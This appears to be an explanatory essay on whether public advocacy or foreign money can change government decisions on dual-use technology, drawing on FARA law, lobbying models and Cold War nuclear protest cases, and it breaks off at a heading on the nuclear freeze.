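# Whether public advocacy or foreign funding can steer government decisions on dual-use technology

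## What it means to steer a government's decision

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor generates electricity and can produce plutonium for bombs. Encryption protects both bank transfers and military orders, and the same AI chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. Governments decide whether to fund, build, buy, export, use or ban such technologies. Campaigners, scientists, companies and other states try to influence those decisions, and critics of a campaign often claim that a rival state is paying for it.

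In debates about foreign-funded advocacy, people often treat three claims as one: that a campaign existed, that someone abroad paid for it, and that it changed the government's decision. Each claim needs its own evidence. Bank records can prove the payment, but they don't show whether the campaign changed any minister's position. A mass movement can also change a government's decision without foreign money.

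### Where a government can say yes or no

A decision point is a moment at which a government can say yes or no. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at technologies that governments or researchers had restrained or given up, and most of these examples come from that survey:

- Funding: in 1971 the US Senate cut off money for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that had already received over $1 billion from the government.
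- Siting: in 1991 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed Semipalatinsk, the largest nuclear test site in the Soviet Union.
- Procurement: between 2011 and 2020 Western governments cancelled 61 automated systems for tasks such as fraud detection and facial recognition.
- Deployment: in 1978 President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, which NATO had planned to station in Western Europe.
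- Export: in October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a license.
- Rules of use: in 1972 the US military stopped Operation Popeye, its attempt to lengthen the monsoon over North Vietnamese supply roads, two days after a journalist exposed it.
- Joining a treaty: by 1995 Kazakhstan had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some of the examples here are not dual-use in the strict sense (the Boeing was an airliner), but the government faces the same kind of choice. A campaign can succeed at one of these points and have no effect at the next, so anyone making a claim about influence has to specify which decision they mean.

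### Advocacy and foreign money

Advocacy is an attempt by people outside government to change its decisions through argument or pressure. Protest is the most visible kind. The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, began demonstrating against nuclear tests in Kazakhstan in 1989 and, according to Harrison, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled that year. Expert advice is less visible. A network of American and Soviet specialists persuaded two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to create the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which the Department of Defense helped former Soviet republics dismantle their weapons. Lobbying was part of the opposition to the Boeing 2707, with more than 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups pressing Congress to end the project. Companies as well as campaigners can use litigation. After Germany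 decided to close its nuclear plants, the energy company Vattenfall brought a claim for €4.7 billion in compensation.

Foreign funding is money or other support from abroad, given either to a campaign that tries to influence a decision or directly to the government making it. Open funding has a public source, as in Cooperative Threat Reduction, where everyone involved knew that Washington was paying. Funding is covert when someone hides its source from the public or from the government under pressure. In May 2026, according to Mondaq's *FARA's Future*, a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera and an associate over secret lobbying of US officials for Venezuela's government and its state oil company, in connection with a $50 million contract. The same month Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. Before her election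 she had helped run a website that passed for Chinese-American community news and published material at the direction of Chinese officials. The secret in her case was more who gave the instructions than who paid. Neither prosecution had to prove that any American official's decision had changed.

Disclosure was the central issue in both cases. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people to register with the Justice Department if they act at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal" and do political work, public relations, fundraising or government lobbying for it inside the United States. It does not forbid working for a foreign power. Under the statute, which the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* reproduces, foreign principals include foreign governments, parties, companies, associations and private individuals. Agents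 must register within ten days, submit their contracts, report what they receive and spend, and file an update every six months. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that agents must label the material they distribute, and that a willful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The exemptions cover diplomats, private commerce, humanitarian fundraising, legal representation in court, and religious, academic, scientific or artistic work that stays out of politics. They also cover activity that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest, and lobbyists registered under the separate Lobbying Disclosure Act, unless a foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.

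Foreign money alone therefore does not turn a campaign group into a foreign agent. ICNL (2026), a nonprofit legal center that wants Congress to narrow the act, describes a March 2024 advisory opinion on an American nonprofit that had a grant from a foreign nonprofit. The department found that the group did not have to register, because it was pursuing its own objectives, no foreign government directed it, and the donor did not significantly influence the work. That boundary may shift, because the department proposed new rules in January 2025. It had not adopted them by September 2026 but has indicated that a final version is coming. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* reports on a public reminder the department issued on September 16, 2026, that even demonstrations can require registration if people hold them as agents of a foreign power.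 An entry in the register shows that someone openly worked for a foreign principal, but a missing entry could mean that there was no foreign principal, that an exemption applied, or that somebody broke the law.

### Who is able to refuse

Outside pressure works only on people who can act on it, and who they are depends on who controls the technology. Under state control, a government owns or runs the program that develops it. Only the government can stop the program, whether through its leader, its ministers or the legislature that funds it. Its scientists and officers can object or resign, but they cannot stop the program themselves. Popeye and Semipalatinsk were both under state control.

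A commercial developer is a private company that develops the technology and sells it to governments and others. The company can decline to build or sell it, and the government can decline to buy it or can withhold a license. Campaigners can put pressure on either one, but a company may give way for reasons that have little to do with them. DuPont, a leading producer of the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, came to support an international limit on them after it realized that regulation could open a more profitable market for its substitutes. Harrison also suspects that universities yield more easily than companies that have already spent large sums on a project. Universities ran both of the prominent geoengineering experiments that researchers called off amid public opposition, whereas private corporations lead AI research.

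Open release means publishing a technology so that anyone can copy and run it. For AI, this usually means publishing the weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, of what is then called an open-weight model. Before publication, the developer can refuse to release it, and a government may be able to stop the developer. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies. A government can still decline to use the technology itself and can punish particular uses on its own territory, but everyone who holds a copy makes a separate choice about using it. Cheap equipment can create a similar situation without any publication. While the university experiments with reflective particles in the stratosphere were stalled, an independent researcher in Britain, with no university committee that opponents could write to, secretly ran small ones in October 2021 and September 2022 using hardware that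 cost less than $1,000.

### Counterfactual influence

A campaign's counterfactual influence on a decision is the probability of that decision with the campaign minus its probability without it. Suppose a government had a 60% chance of abandoning a weapon if nobody protested and an 80% chance if people did. The protest's influence would be 20 percentage points. Influence can also be zero, or negative if the protest makes the government more determined to keep the weapon.

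Steering a government's decision means changing it from what it would otherwise have been, which can only be inferred. A government that abandons a technology after a campaign may have done so because costs were rising or the technology didn't work. A single event can also influence both the public and the cabinet. Germany's chancellor announced a moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, which had also brought huge crowds onto the streets, so it is hard to separate the protests' effect on her decision from the meltdown's.

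Even the order of events can be misleading evidence of influence. SPICE, one of the two geoengineering experiments, drew hostile press coverage in September 2011, and its organizers postponed it on September 26. Later that day the ETC Group, a campaigning organization, published an open letter against it that more than 50 groups eventually signed. The team cancelled the experiment the following April. The project's principal scientist, Matthew Watson, blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent application. Because the postponement also came before the letter, someone who knew only about the letter and the cancellation could give the campaigners too much credit. They may still deserve some, because the organizers had anticipated their opposition when they postponed the experiment. Harrison gives them 10 to 30 percentage points.

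In the same survey, Harrison estimates the influence of protest on three decisions about nuclear weapons: 1–15 percentage points for Sweden's abandonment of its bomb program, 5–15 for Kazakhstan's denuclearization, and 20–40 for President Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. The estimate falls to 5–15 for the arms treaties that followed Reagan's move. That drop is reasonable because a treaty requires a second government and more time, and both introduce other causes.

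Sweden was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up the option in 1968. By then its leaders had come to think that a small arsenal would deter little and might drag the country into a war, and the governing Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state. Opinion had also shifted from support in the 1950s to such widespread opposition in the 1960s that going ahead would have split the party. The size of the estimate therefore depends on how much of that shift the anti-bomb groups caused, and Harrison admits not having studied the case in detail.

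In Kazakhstan, the evidence that public protest steered the government is strong for the decision to close the nuclear test site and thin for the decision to give up the warheads. Nazarbayev acknowledged that the protests were key to closing the site, but his acknowledgment did not extend to the warheads. Kazakhstan inherited them in 1991, and by 1992 he was suggesting that the country should stay a nuclear power for a time, citing fear of Russia and the technical difficulty of disarming. American diplomacy, backed by open American funding and technical help, then brought him back toward giving up the warheads, which Kazakhstan did by 1995.

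These numbers are informed guesses. Harrison reports spending two to five hours on each case and discloses having taken part in AI protests. Harrison deliberately chose cases in which protest might have mattered, so the survey cannot show how often campaigns fail. None of the ranges includes zero, which seems too confident given the time spent on each case. Hindsight introduces an error in the opposite direction, because once a state has given up a technology, it is easy to conclude that the technology never had a future and would have been abandoned without the campaign.

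The original post also contained a mistake in its arithmetic, which a reader pointed out in the comments. Harrison had defined influence as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without protests. That formula assumes the protests made restraint certain, when it may still have been a close call. In the earlier example, where the probability of restraint was 60% without protests and 80% with them, the formula gives 40 percentage points, but the true influence is 20. The formula overstates influence by the probability that the government would have gone the other way despite the protests, which nobody knows. Harrison accepted the point and redefined influence as the probability of restraint with protests minus the probability without them.

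### Evidence that narrows the range

Dated internal records are the best evidence of whether a campaign changed a decision. Minutes, memoranda and diaries can show whether officials had already decided before the campaign began, and whether they discussed it in private. Public explanations are weaker evidence because politicians dislike admitting that they gave in to pressure but also like to appear responsive. Nazarbayev, for example, lost little by sharing the credit for closing the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site with a popular movement. Stated reasons are more useful when a historian can compare what a leader said before and after the campaign, and can date the change.

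Comparable cases without a campaign help estimate the probability to subtract, which is the chance that the government would have made the same decision anyway. The US government dropped Operation Plowshare, its project to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, mainly because the geopolitical rationale had faded, costs were rising and the idea was not commercially viable. Governments abandon dual-use programs without much public pressure, so this probability is seldom close to zero. Ukraine and Belarus gave up their Soviet warheads in the same years as Kazakhstan without a protest movement at a test site, which is a reason to keep the estimate of the Kazakh campaign's effect low. The comparison is imperfect because both countries had lived through the Chernobyl disaster.

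Estimating the effect of foreign money requires a second subtraction, because a foreign-funded campaign might have gone ahead without that money. Suppose an effective campaign raises the chance of a decision by 20 percentage points, and foreign money raised the chance of an effective campaign from 80% to 90%. If the money worked only through the campaign, it raised the chance of the decision by a tenth of 20 points, or 2 points.

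## How money and information from abroad change a government's calculation

A foreign state that wants another government to give up a technology can reward the people who decide, or it can change what those people and their voters believe. Economists have a well-developed theory of rewards, which they built to explain tariffs, and a much less developed theory of secret persuasion. The arithmetic in both is simple, but claims about foreign influence usually omit it, so they include no estimate of how much a rival would have to spend or what it could lose if discovered.

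### Bidding for a decision

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modeled trade policy as a kind of auction. Industry lobbies offer politicians contributions in return for favorable tariffs, and the politicians care both about how much they collect and about the welfare of voters in general. In the usual notation, the government chooses the policy that maximizes

G = aW + C

Here G is the government's payoff. W is domestic welfare, the country's total gain or loss from the policy, measured in money. C is the total contributions the government receives for that policy, and a is the weight it puts on a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government chooses the policy that brings in the most contributions, while if a is very large, contributions hardly affect its choice.

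C can come entirely from abroad. *Foreign influence and domestic policy* (Aidt, Albornoz and Hauk, 2019) surveys the research on why outsiders pay. It starts from what it calls a policy externality, in which one country's choice helps or harms another and so gives the other a reason to try to change it. But W does not include the foreigner's gains and losses. A foreign state can therefore only pay to prevent a decision that harms it, while a domestic industry can also complain that the decision damages the country.

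Aidt and colleagues report that 41 countries, including the United States, ban or restrict foreign donations to political parties, but foreigners can still hire professional lobbyists. Liu (2021), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, used filings under FARA, the American disclosure law, to show that lobbyists for foreign clients direct their resources strategically to get access to officials.

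In an invented example, a government must decide whether to choose restraint, meaning that it would stop or delay a technology it could otherwise have. The country would lose 100 from restraint, and a, the weight the government gives that loss, is 0.5. Restraint therefore lowers the government's own payoff by 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the side for restraint must outbid the side against by more than 50. If an industry opposed to restraint will pay 20, a rival state needs to offer more than 70, so an offer of 80 succeeds. If the industry will pay 40, the rival needs more than 90, and the same offer fails. The offer still has an effect, because the industry must pay at least 30 to defeat it. Proof that a rival offered 80 is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on the opposing bid and on what the country would lose.

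The example's value of 0.5 for a is far below an estimate for a real government. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that the government valued welfare between 50 and 88 times as much as contributions, a result they described as surprisingly high. With a at 50, the rival in the example would have to outbid the industry by 5,000, fifty times the 100 that restraint costs the country. The rival would spend far less by compensating the country. A public payment of 100 raises W by 100 and cancels the loss, and a small amount on top outweighs the industry's 20. Whenever a is above 1, open compensation costs a foreign power less than paying politicians does.

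That estimate covers tariffs in a single year, so it may not hold for weapons. And if competing industries' contributions largely cancelled each other out, policy could have stayed close to the public interest even though politicians were willing to trade it for money. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt claims that a modest sum bought a decision that badly hurt the country.

Aidt and colleagues use a version of the model in which the target's government maximizes W + C, so a is 1 and the smallest offer that works equals the country's loss. They add that the target must believe the reward will arrive. If the foreign power cannot commit to paying at all, its offer is worth no more than no offer. This problem matters more for secret deals than for public ones, because a treaty or an aid budget gives some assurance, while a politician who takes a secret promise cannot go to court if the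 money doesn't come.

Threats can take fewer resources than rewards, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Threats must also be credible, and threats of sanctions often aren't, because many countries have to cooperate in enforcing them.

### When the support is secret

Persuasion tries to change what people think W is. A rival that wants restraint can pay for research, advertising or organizers that argue the technology is dangerous. It has an obvious reason to hide its part, since an audience that knows who is paying will discount the message, but it then risks being exposed.

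A simple model needs three numbers. Let d be the percentage points that covert support adds to the chance of restraint if nobody notices, b the points it subtracts if somebody discovers it before the decision, and q the probability of discovery. The expected effect is then

(1 − q)d − qb

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival's support makes restraint 5 points more likely if it stays secret (d = 5) and 10 points less likely if it is discovered (b = 10). If q is the probability of discovery, the expected effect is 5 − 15q. That is a gain of 2 points at a one-in-five chance of discovery and a loss of 2.5 points at an even chance. The effect turns negative once q exceeds d/(d + b), which is one third here, so a rival that expects a large backlash needs to be very sure its support will stay secret.

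Two effects of discovery could make b larger than d. It can discredit people in a campaign who never took foreign money, and it can make an official who was leaning toward restraint look like the rival's instrument. Both are worth looking for in the record of Soviet support for campaigns against NATO weapons. A false accusation may do some of the same damage until it is disproved, which gives people who oppose restraint a motive to make one. That motive is relevant to the dispute over American data centers.

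Real values of b are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns open lobbying for countries whose reputation has suddenly fallen. In *Sleeping with the enemy?*, Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2026) digitized records of more than 10 million contacts between members of Congress and lobbyists for foreign interests, reported under FARA between 1999 and 2016. They searched *New York Times* coverage for months in which a country received unusually heavy and unusually negative attention. After dropping events that were too close together, they had 17 shocks across 14 countries, including the September 11 attacks for Saudi Arabia and the 2003 dispute over Iraq for France and Germany. For each shock, they split politicians by whether they had had more or less contact than average with that country's lobbyists over the previous two years, and compared the two groups.

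Voters did notice, and donations from a politician's own district or state fell for the closely tied politicians relative to the others. Donations from elsewhere showed no clear effect. Before a shock, the closely tied politicians spoke more warmly about the country in congressional hearings than the others did, though afterwards that difference almost disappeared. Lobbying continued, but lobbyists shifted toward calls and emails with the closely tied politicians and held more in-person meetings with politicians who had few previous ties. The latter began to speak more favorably about the country.

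On this evidence, exposure does real harm, but mainly to the visible allies, and a lobbyist can reduce the harm by finding new ones. A protest movement is less able to do that because its leaders and members are publicly known. The comparison is limited because these relationships were already on a public register, and the shocks were bad news about a country rather than the discovery that it had been secretly paying someone, which would presumably be worse.

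### What foreign lobbying has bought

Foreign governments and other overseas interests spent more than $5 billion in a decade to gain influence in the United States, according to a count by the watchdog OpenSecrets cited by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The money came from more than 180 countries, with China, Saudi Arabia and Russia spending the most. Lobbyists' filings show whom they contacted, and the Quincy Institute's *New Research* (2024) describes a new public database of all foreign registrants' political activities and campaign contributions.

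How much foreign agents disclose depends on enforcement. Responsible Statecraft's *Foreign agent disclosures already down more than 30%* found that agents disclosed over 30 percent less of their talking points and other distributed materials in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. The drop came after the Trump administration said that enforcing the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) would not be a priority, and it does not show that foreign influence fell.

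Researchers studying what foreign money achieves have mostly looked at trade. In *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy*, Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006) assembled data on foreign political activity in the United States. They started from the observation that foreign lobbying might benefit Americans, since if trade barriers make a country poorer, foreign exporters who lobby against them may leave it better off. Aidt and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that foreign lobbying influences American trade policy. They also cite a study of 48 less developed countries, which found that foreign firms that lobbied gained substantial tax and regulatory benefits.

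The auction model helps explain why exporters might succeed. If a tariff cut is worth 100 to the country and a is 0.5, the exporters start 50 ahead. Domestic producers still lose if they outbid the exporters by less than 50. A rival that wants restraint costing the country 100 starts 50 behind.

*Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024) uses the FARA filings to track individual meetings. It covers more than 230,000 meetings from 2000 to 2018, about 180,000 of them with members of Congress and most of the rest with staff of federal agencies. Access is very unequal, with the median country's lobbyists meeting 11 legislators a year and those of a country at the 90th percentile meeting almost 90. Countries whose lobbyists held more meetings received more American aid, but this is weak evidence of influence, since a government already likely to receive aid has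 more reason to ask for meetings.

Grotteria and colleagues' stronger test concerns state and local subsidies to companies, and it gives good evidence that a foreign government's connection to a legislator helped companies from its country get them. When a legislator dies, the foreign governments that had been meeting that legislator lose a connection for reasons unrelated to subsidies. The researchers compared companies from those countries with other foreign companies that received subsidies in the same area but whose governments had never met the legislator. After the death, a connected company's chance of receiving a subsidy fell by 5 percentage points relative to the others, and the amount fell by 70 percent.

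An earlier account of the same project, *Foreign influence benefits foreign firms and governments* (2023), reports that legislators who met a country's lobbyists more often were more likely to sponsor tariff bills in its favor. When the lobbyists had met members of a committee, bills their country wanted were also more likely to get through that committee, and bills it disliked were more likely to stall there. These are associations, and lobbyists may spend their time with legislators who already agree with them.

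### From tariffs to weapons

None of these studies measures whether a foreign state persuaded Washington to forgo a military technology. Grotteria and colleagues mention that Saudi Arabia's lobbyists helped to win congressional approval for arms sales, but only as an illustration. Saudi Arabia also wanted the United States to sell weapons, which put American manufacturers on its side.

Lobbyists do reach the right people. Espinosa and colleagues found that over 60 percent of contacts were with members of the armed services, appropriations and foreign relations committees. But a meeting doesn't guarantee the decision a lobbyist wants, and security decisions differ from trade decisions in ways that should make foreign money less effective on security.

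A subsidy for a tire factory interests few people outside the district, and the politicians who award it have wide discretion. A decision to give up a weapon or slow a strategic industry draws scrutiny from the press, the opposition party, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, some of which look for foreign interference. This scrutiny raises q and b. It probably raises a as well, because a politician who compromises national defense for gain has more to fear from voters than one who grants a tax break.

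Which country benefits also matters. Most of the lobbying in the FARA data comes from states that want aid, trade or protection from Washington, and an American official can help them without feeling that the United States has lost. Help for a military rival is harder to justify. There are signs of this even in trade policy. During the tariff war with China, lobbying helped large American firms win exemptions, but officials overwhelmingly turned down requests from firms that owned subsidiaries in China.

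Influence on trade policy is also easier to measure statistically than influence on weapons decisions. A government sets thousands of tariffs and hands out thousands of subsidies, so a researcher can detect a modest average effect. It decides whether to build a particular weapon only once or twice. If foreign money had changed the likelihood of one of those decisions by 5 percentage points, no regression could reveal it, and a historian would have to look for evidence in minutes and diaries.

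Aidt and colleagues review studies of votes on war and peace by countries with temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Members that depend on aid receive more of it during their term if they vote as the donor wishes. This suggests that states do pay for security decisions and that others accept the money. But a poor country may have planned to vote that way anyway, and voting on someone else's war requires it to give up far less than forgoing a capability of its own would.

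### Could a rival buy restraint?

If two states compete for a military or industrial lead, anything that slows the leader helps the one behind. This is a clear policy externality, and it gives the rival a reason to try to influence the leader's decisions. The effort doesn't have to work often to be worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay in the leading country were worth $10 billion to its rival and a covert campaign cost $10 million. Ignoring the penalties for getting caught, the campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of the delay by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

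A reply in the forum discussion *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?* answers "definitely not". The writer argues that the United States spent trillions of dollars in Afghanistan, whose economy is a tiny fraction of the size of America's, and still could not keep the Taliban from returning to power. In the writer's view, Russia and China have a little influence on America through propaganda and by inflaming its internal divisions, but neither can produce an important change there "with anything approaching reliability."

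Afghanistan is not a close comparison, because the United States was trying to hold up an entire political order against an armed enemy. A rival that wants restraint may only need to tip a close vote or prolong a delay that many people in the country already favor. The balance of power is a stronger reason to doubt that foreign influence will work. Aidt and colleagues model a dominant foreign power and a weaker target, and most of their examples fit that model, such as the IMF lending to countries in financial trouble or rich donors paying for votes at the UN. A state trying to slow a technological leader is usually in the opposite position. It cannot offer the leader enough aid to matter, and its threats carry less weight. If superpowers often fail to steer small, poor countries, a challenger should expect to fail more often against a large, rich and suspicious one.

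The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the argument from motive is about why a rival might spend the money and the forum reply is about whether it could count on the result. A government could rationally fund a hundred influence efforts even if it expected nearly all of them to change nothing, so the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that nobody tried.

A rival might also decide against trying to slow the leader. If its engineers learn from what the leader publishes, slowing the leader would slow them too. The rival could instead spend the money on its own program, where the return is easier to predict and exposure is less of a worry.

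### Belief and common interest

The auction model treats W as a known number, but in real disputes over technology, people mostly argue about its value. Suppose that scientists convince the government in the earlier example that restraint would spare the country a loss of 30 instead of costing it 100. With a still at 0.5, restraint now starts 15 ahead, and it wins even if nobody pays for it and the industry offers 10 against it. Whether or not the scientists are sincere, changing W has shifted the balance by 65, not far short of the rival's 80.

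Foreign money can also reach people who already hold the view it is meant to promote. A grant may pay for a conference or a larger office without changing what anyone there thinks. To show that the money caused recipients to hold a view, an investigator would need to find that their view changed after the money came. If it didn't, the investigator might still be able to make the weaker claim that the money helped them spread it.

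Agreement between a foreign power and a domestic group does not prove that foreign money shaped the group's position. Aidt and colleagues assume that, even before anyone is paid, the foreign power's preferences are closer to those of some groups in the target country than to those of others. They also describe conditions in which foreign lobbying benefits the target country. If the foreign power wants the same thing as a domestic group that is too poorly organized to lobby for itself, its pressure can correct a bias in the country's own politics, though it also makes the decision somewhat less legitimate.

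A rival's gain also doesn't have to be the target's loss. Suppose two states can each build a dangerous weapon, with these invented payoffs. If both build it, each loses 50, and if neither does, both stay at zero. If only one builds it, that state gains 20 and the other loses 80. Whatever the other state does, each does better by building, so both build and lose 50, even though both would be better off if neither did. Aidt and colleagues describe this kind of situation, the prisoner's dilemma, as one of the main reasons for international agreements.

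In this example, each state would gain from the other's restraint, by 70 if it builds the weapon itself and by 80 if it doesn't. We therefore can't tell whether a campaign for restraint is harmful from the fact that a rival would benefit from it. The target's loss rises from 50 to 80 if it refrains alone, but falls to zero if the rival refrains too. The important questions for the target are whether the rival's program also stops and whether anyone can check that it has.

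## Mass protest and nuclear weapons policy

Three American campaigns against nuclear weapons during the Cold War came just before or during a change in US policy. Opponents of radioactive fallout campaigned for years before the 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere. Residents near planned anti-missile sites protested in 1968–69, and President Nixon moved the sites. The nuclear freeze campaign of 1980–84 overlapped with President Reagan's turn to negotiation. Historians and former officials still disagree about how much the protesters caused these policy changes.

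### How protest reaches a president

Protesters first need a large part of the public to pay attention to the issue. Presidents can usually leave nuclear policy to specialists because most people would rather not think about it. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that attention rises mainly when specialists disagree and the losing side turns to the public for help. Organizers can prepare for such moments but rarely create them. Attention fades once the government seems to be managing the problem, even if it hasn't solved it.

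Politicians must then expect to lose votes by ignoring the issue. This step fails when many people hold an opinion but few vote on it, or when the opinion depends on how a pollster words the question. In one poll cited in *Calling to Halt*, a history of the freeze campaign, 72 percent of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but the figures roughly reversed when they were asked about a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage.

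Allies in the legislature can turn public pressure into action a president can't ignore, such as refusing to fund a missile. But Congress doesn't negotiate treaties, and members who adopt a popular cause can weaken its demands until the demands no longer commit them to anything.

Finally, the president has to gain something by changing policy, such as a treaty to sign before an election or support in Congress for the rest of the defense budget. A hawkish president may find this easier, since voters are less likely to suspect a hawk of giving too much away. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), which examines whether hawks are better than doves at getting arms treaties ratified, accepts that the theory identifies a real asymmetry between them. This last step fails if the president thinks restraint would leave the country behind, or can calm the public with a speech.

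If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance of succeeding after the previous one succeeded, a campaign would complete all four one time in sixteen. But a campaign can sometimes skip steps. An official who already favors restraint can use a protest as an argument inside the government, and a president may act early to keep an electoral threat from growing.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

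Hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and later Women Strike for Peace campaigned to end the tests. President Eisenhower was willing to consider arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as the "Atoms for Peace" proposal. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) concludes that protest at home and abroad made his administration realize that any talks would have to give priority to testing.

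Some of the evidence comes from officials' own statements. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) quotes President Eisenhower telling government weapons scientists who wanted to continue testing in 1957 that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms." When the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles concluded that world opinion would force Washington to offer one too. The American, British and Soviet governments began a voluntary moratorium that year, which lasted until the Soviets resumed testing in the fall of 1961. President Kennedy then waited nearly eight months before resuming atmospheric tests, after his secretary of state had warned of a serious political reaction.

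Kennedy also used a campaigner as a go-between. In November 1962 he asked Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, to persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins shuttled between the two men and helped write the speech in which Kennedy announced new negotiations in June 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that summer. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for pushing Kennedy toward the treaty.

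In *Struggling with The Bomb*, Ford (2025), a former State Department official, replies that Washington accepted limits on testing only when they suited American security. He takes much of his evidence from Knopf's own earlier book on protest and arms control. By the time the government was ready to agree, it had learned to test deep underground, and its scientists had shown that they could monitor a ban. Eisenhower's advisers also believed that another round of Soviet tests might correct a flaw in the Soviet hydrogen bomb, so an immediate halt would favor the United States. Ford treats these as Eisenhower's conditions for accepting the 1963 treaty, but Eisenhower had left office more than two years earlier, so they are better evidence about the moratorium and the talks that began under him.

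Ford's facts explain why the government had come to find a ban acceptable, but not why Eisenhower, who preferred other proposals, ended up negotiating about testing. The records from 1957 and 1958 are good evidence that public pressure was a large part of the reason. The evidence that public pressure helped produce the treaty itself is weaker, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a month before Kennedy met with Cousins, had given Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reason to reduce tension.

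The treaty also allowed underground tests to continue, although banning them would have done more to slow the arms race than any other part of a test ban. Negotiators had discussed such a ban, but the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. The treaty addressed the fallout that had frightened the public, but laboratories could keep testing, and Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963. Many activists thought the danger had passed or moved on to opposing the war in Vietnam.

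### Anti-missile sites near the suburbs

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to defend the country against a small Chinese missile attack. The Army wanted some of the interceptors close to large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents didn't want nuclear warheads nearby, and many of their objections, about safety and property values, were the kind people now raise against data centers. Scientists who doubted that the system would work helped the residents make their case. In January 1969 a hostile crowd filled an Army briefing in Reading, a suburb of Boston.

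Nixon had taken office that month. In February his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended work on the sites for a review, and on March 14 Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system called Safeguard. It used much of the same technology, but its first sites were to protect missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. Nixon publicly justified the change on strategic grounds, saying that even a heavy defense of the cities could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack, and that Moscow might see it as preparation for an American first strike. He said that defending the missiles would instead preserve the ability to retaliate.

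The new plan also moved the warheads away from the suburbs, so there were both strategic and political reasons to adopt it. A new administration would probably have reviewed Sentinel even without the protests, but the timing suggests that they influenced both the pause and the choice of new sites. They did not persuade Nixon to give up missile defense. Ford quotes an April 1969 memorandum in which Nixon still wanted protection against China or another small nuclear power.

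By August 1969 the argument had moved from the suburbs to the Senate, where Safeguard survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two sites. As Ford points out, Knopf concedes in his book that Johnson had put strategic arms talks on his agenda when there was no sizable protest against nuclear weapons, so the protesters should not be credited with starting the negotiations. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also feared that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead.

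The protesters may have affected what Nixon was willing to trade. He had barely got his missile defense system through the Senate, so he had less to lose by accepting limits on it. But many people wanted the treaty for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. Meyer counts the treaty as a win for the activists, though not one they could easily boast about, because some had opposed missile defense to end the arms race and others to keep deterrence working.

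### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt a mutual, verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put on a ballot. Voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved a version that November, on the day Reagan won the presidency, and more than 150 Vermont town meetings did the same in March 1982.

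On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched through New York to a rally in Central Park, the largest demonstration in American history until then. According to the Kroc Institute, more than 18 million Americans voted on a nuclear freeze that year, and 60 percent of them supported it. Reagan said "foreign agents" were behind the freeze campaign, though he conceded that most of its supporters were sincere.

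The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. After the November elections brought in more supporters, it passed another in May 1983, by 278 to 149. In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024), a scholar who took part in the movement, calls the second text "practically devoid of meaning." Amendments had lengthened it from 16 lines to 152, and it left the president to decide "when and how" to freeze, although the campaign had called for an immediate halt. Within weeks both houses voted to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that the campaign opposed. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

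Cortright still counts the House vote as a gain, because the White House had fought the resolution hard and the result made the government seem to be changing its position. The vote may have helped the campaign's reputation, but the resolution was not binding and did not limit any weapon.

### Did the freeze bring Reagan to the table?

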